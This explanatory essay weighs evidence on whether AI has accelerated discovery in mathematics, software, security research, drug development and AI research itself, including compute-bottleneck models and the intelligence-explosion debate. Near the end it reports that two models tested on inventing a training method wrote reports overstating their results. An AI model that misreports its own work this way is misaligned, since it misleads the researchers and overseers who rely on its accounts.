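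Until recently there were almost no AI discoveries to compare. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), a survey of public records of discoveries, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed in April 2025 that AI models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery.

### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent rate is sixteen times that record and more than sixty times the average. The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent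 Alpöge of Anthropic found in November with the company's internal models.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had found over the previous decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI mostly disproves conjectures by finding counterexamples, even though computers can search for them quickly.

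The proofs were also cheap. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

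Most of the speed-up from AI is very recent. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* described the acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to measure. It found that AI had helped to solve three entries on five well-known lists of open problems in 2026, one of them only half of a two-part problem. On one of these lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, people had solved just under two problems a year since 2019. For the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, even the earlier rate is uncertain. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years before anyone updated the list.

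djbinder's ranking measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Some famous problems are also linked, so one new idea can settle several of them. Neither point could plausibly explain a sixtyfold increase, though. In mathematics, for now, gains in intelligence have clearly outrun the growth in difficulty, and the fourth premise is false.

It is much less clear whether that will last. The 100 problems had built up over decades, and AI systems could work on all of them at once as soon as the systems were good enough. A sudden tenfold increase in research effort on chips would similarly produce a burst of progress that slows down as the easier gains run out. OpenAI's model also failed on about nine-tenths of the problems it tried, and those are presumably harder for AI than the ones it solved. If the next generation of models solves most of the problems it failed on, the burst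 will look more like a lasting acceleration.

None of this has yet produced better technology. Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers could use the ideas for new things, some of them practical. Understanding the papers would take people a long time, and they might leave that to AI as well, though Aaronson would prefer to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

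### Software

Writing software doesn't require physical work either, and programmers took up AI earlier than almost anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that do a whole task alone.

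The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three:

| What they counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

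Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the need for people to review the changes, decide which ones to accept and prepare the release, because AI has sped up those jobs much less than typing code. Part of the drop may also be because AI tools often write longer programs than a person would, so 17 times as many lines probably never represented 17 times as much useful work. Longer programs can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the gains also shrink between pull requests and releases.

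The gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may need longer to find them.

The study is observational, and developers who adopt AI tools may have been about to become busier anyway. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and confirmed that the two groups had similar trends before adoption. The data also omit most software that companies write for their own use.

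Human code review is a bottleneck in software, but better AI might remove it because reviewing code is a kind of thinking, not a physical process. A company that trusted an AI system to review and release its code could skip the wait for human reviewers, whereas a company testing a drug would still have to wait to see how patients respond.

### Security flaws and faster algorithms

Programmers have started finding security flaws in software much faster. The table uses the counts in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, and the last column scales the part of 2026 that they cover up to a full year:

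| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI accounts for much of the rise in the first two rows. Only 26 of the 1,927 Microsoft reports mention AI, though people who use AI to find a flaw don't always say so. The new flaws tend to be less serious. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were in the lowest severity category.

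Attackers haven't kept pace with the discoveries. By one company's count, the number of known flaws rose 45 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number attackers had exploited rose 10 percent. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so this gap may close.

AI has not clearly sped up the improvement of algorithms, even though this needs no physical work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* followed seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, and as of August none showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, and 2026 looked no different. Gurobi, a program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became 13 percent faster in 2022 and only 0.6 percent faster in 2025. The record in a well-known competition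 to compress a file of Wikipedia text had not improved since October 2023.

This is surprising because researchers using AI had announced better solutions to many individual optimisation problems. One team reported in January 2026 that it had improved on the best known result for every problem it attempted, at trivial cost. Perhaps these seven cases are unusually hard to improve because experts have already spent years working on them with automated tests. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret.

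One of the seven has changed since August. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the exponent for multiplying large tables of numbers by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October result lowered it by about 0.12, fifty times as much. The result is a theorem about extremely large tables, so a proof is enough to establish it, and nobody has to run the algorithm. A change to Stockfish counts as an improvement only if the program plays better, and testers run 20,000 games with each version to measure its progress. So whether AI has sped up progress on a problem may depend on whether a proof can settle it or it needs experiments, even ones run on a computer.

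### Drugs, laboratories and power lines

Progress is harder to measure in the physical sciences, where there is rarely a list of problems to count. The length of particular projects is more informative. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The project produced a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, compared with a more usual three or four years. The first volunteers received the drug in late 2021, and Insilico published the results of a trial with 71 patients in June 2025. By then human testing had taken more than twice as long as the design work, and the large final trials had not begun.

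Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers relied heavily on computer calculations, has gone further. Its final trials began in late 2023, and the drug company Takeda reported good results in December 2025. Those trials alone took longer than Insilico's whole design stage. For both drugs, computers helped with the early stages and did little to shorten the later ones, much as we would expect from the second premise. But two drugs are a very small sample, and their designers used much weaker AI than companies have now.

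Automated laboratories can run many experiments at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had used GPT-5 to choose experiments for Ginkgo's machines, in search of a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. They tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 percent. A person could hardly have planned about 6,000 mixtures per round by hand, but the model could plan each new round only after the previous round's results came in. No human team worked on the same problem with the same machines for comparison, so nobody can say how much time the model saved.

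Data centre construction is better evidence about the limits of money than about the limits of intelligence. AI companies want data centres urgently and can pay for them, but they still have to wait. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, and they will not build them all. Part of the delay comes from making transformers and stringing cables, and part comes from waiting for permission, which a government could speed up without new technology.

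### Why the fields are hard to compare

In these cases, AI sped up mathematics enormously, software somewhat, and drug trials hardly at all. This pattern suggests a separate physical bottleneck, though other differences between mathematics and medicine could also explain it.

Mathematics is much easier to check. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs or formal versions and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models, because a program can grade millions of practice problems. Models might be better at mathematics than at biology simply because they have had more of this training.

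Easy checking and freedom from physical work are hard to separate as explanations, though. Biological claims, for example, are hard to check largely because checking them requires experiments. Philosophy needs no laboratory but has no reliable way to check answers, so its rate of progress might help to tell the two explanations apart, but nobody yet keeps a useful count of solved problems in philosophy.

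Physical fields have also had much less time to respond. The surge in mathematics came in the second half of 2026. If a biologist used one of the same models to design an excellent drug in September, the drug would probably still be in animal tests, and it couldn't reach ordinary patients for years. Drug approvals in December 2026 would look the same whether AI was about to transform medicine or had no effect on it. The delay is real, but we can infer very little from the lack of a visible speed-up about how large the eventual one will be.

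People have also spent very different amounts on AI in different fields. Anthropic, for instance, offered up to $100 million worth of its model's time for finding and fixing security flaws, so part of the rise in discovered flaws is due to a huge increase in searching.

### Computing power in AI research

AI research lacks several of these complications. Its experiments involve no patients or mice and usually take between a few minutes and a few months. The companies that run them have the best AI systems and strong reasons to use them. But the experiments need a lot of computing power. If AI systems replaced human researchers and the number of chips stayed fixed, the shortage of chips might soon limit the pace of research.

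Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out and replies to this objection. Machine learning is experimental, so researchers have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Better researchers can waste less computing power, but only until no waste is left. After that, progress would slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

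Economists can express this with a formula that they normally use for factories:

*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the speed of progress in AI software, *L* is the amount of thinking and *K* is the amount of computing power. All three start at 1, which stands for today's level. The parameter *ρ* plays the same part as *θ* in Benjamin Jones's model. If *ρ* is negative and *K* stays at 1, *Y* can never exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*), however much thinking the AI systems do:

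| *ρ* | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

The research group Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of workers and machines in American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for various industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates imply that even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software by somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

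Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. The industrial studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while a forecast for AI has to extrapolate to changes of a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who are cleverer or think faster, and cleverness matters much more in research than in a factory. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times faster, though this is only a guess by a few people.

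Factories also adapt. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers and the same machines, the workers will get in each other's way, but over several years the company can redesign its production to use them. Estimates that cover longer periods therefore tend to give values of *ρ* closer to zero. Forethought adds that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

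Forethought's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

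That answer is reasonable but not decisive, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for the shortage. The earlier study with nearly the same title as Forethought's post also found that the answer depends on whether progress needs ever larger experiments.

A reader of the post objected to the formula by describing a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Someone in that world could set Bob's level to 1, use the same value of *ρ*, and conclude that billions of geniuses would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Today's companies already progress much faster than that. The ceiling therefore depends on assuming that thinking and computing power start in balance, and nobody has shown that they are in balance now.

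Forethought concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range matters little early on. The formula supports this for small increases in thinking. Ten times as much thinking makes progress 2.8 times faster if *ρ* is −0.2 and 3.2 times faster if it is 0. For a thousandfold increase, the figures are about 10 and 32, a large difference when forecasting a date. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, meaning that better software does as much in less than a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would, without any more chips.

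The results from software development seem to point the other way. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how well AI output can replace human effort corresponds to a *ρ* of −3, which in this formula would limit the speed-up to about 26 percent. But the fixed input in their study is human reviewers' time. If AI did all the work of an AI company, reviewers' time would no longer be a limit, and computing power would become the fixed input instead. Their estimate is therefore a good guide only to companies that still rely on people at every stage.

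### Thorstad and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

Besides the fishing pond and the bottlenecks, Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, one of which concerns the burden of proof. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. An explosion within months or a few years requires growth that keeps accelerating, which rarely lasts in nature. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed.

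Thorstad also applies Felten's point to fields beyond chess. In Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, people used exponentially more computing power, but the usual measures of performance rose at best linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This argument has the same weakness as Felten's, because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to suggest a measure that has grown exponentially. The number of famous mathematical problems that AI helps to solve each year is now a plausible candidate, since it has gone from almost none to dozens. But a single jump doesn't establish a trend, and Thorstad argues that growth has to continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

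Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tries to identify the quantity that the two sides disagree about, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much further improvement an AI system gets by using its improved thinking to design better hardware or software. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each improvement makes 0.9 further improvements possible on average, the process dies out after a total of ten, including the first. If each makes 1.1 possible, the process keeps growing.

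Yudkowsky's evidence comes partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although a larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous. Brains would presumably have stopped growing if the benefit of extra brainpower had been falling steeply. Yudkowsky also cites the engineers who repeatedly doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip while their own brains got no faster. He infers that engineers whose minds ran on those chips would have progressed faster still.

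The evolutionary evidence suggests that more intelligence stays useful over a wide range, but evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not research, and our ancestors weren't designing their own brains. Chip engineers' brains stayed the same while their research effort rose eighteenfold, so part of any extra speed would have gone into keeping up with the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky recognised that the historical evidence was hard to interpret and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a formula and check which formulas history rules out. Thorstad's arguments can be read as reasons to expect the return to fall below 1 eventually, but they don't show when.

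### Has AI sped up AI research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

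Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more positive. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements can be true. If each step in AI research is harder than the last, a laboratory needs more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may now supply much of the extra. The index would then rise steadily, as Google found, but its rise would have slowed without AI. Things may also have changed during the autumn, or the chief of an AI company may describe its progress more generously in an interview than its staff do in a safety report. The index is the better evidence on whether progress has accelerated,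 but it can't show what would have happened without AI.

A large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. This cut total training time by 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time.

Public competitions give an outside view of the same kind of work. In one, called nanoGPT, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites an estimate that training became about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times faster each year. Five of the improvements came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar competition for image recognition,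 an AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23 percent, which is not outstanding compared with past improvements there. Some entrants may have used AI without saying so.

Most of these improvements were refinements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent something more original by asking two of them to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

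The companies' models can settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, yet the two in this test couldn't match one recent idea in AI research. That would be surprising if AI research required only thought. A shortage of computing power might be part of the reason, but probably not all of it, since the models also drew the wrong conclusions from the experiments they did run. Mathematics hardly requires choosing experiments or interpreting messy results, and a model can't easily practise these skills on millions of problems with known answers. This is only one task, though, and models have been improving quickly.

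In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else, including computing power, to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated, and some of those models were among the best in the world.

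This suggests that AI can improve without ever larger training runs. It doesn't show that thinking can replace computing power in research, because a company may need a huge number of smaller experiments to find an algorithm that reduces the computing power used in the final training run. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. To settle the matter, a company would have to report how much computing power its experiments used for each improvement in its algorithms, and whether that amount fell as AI systems took over more of the research.
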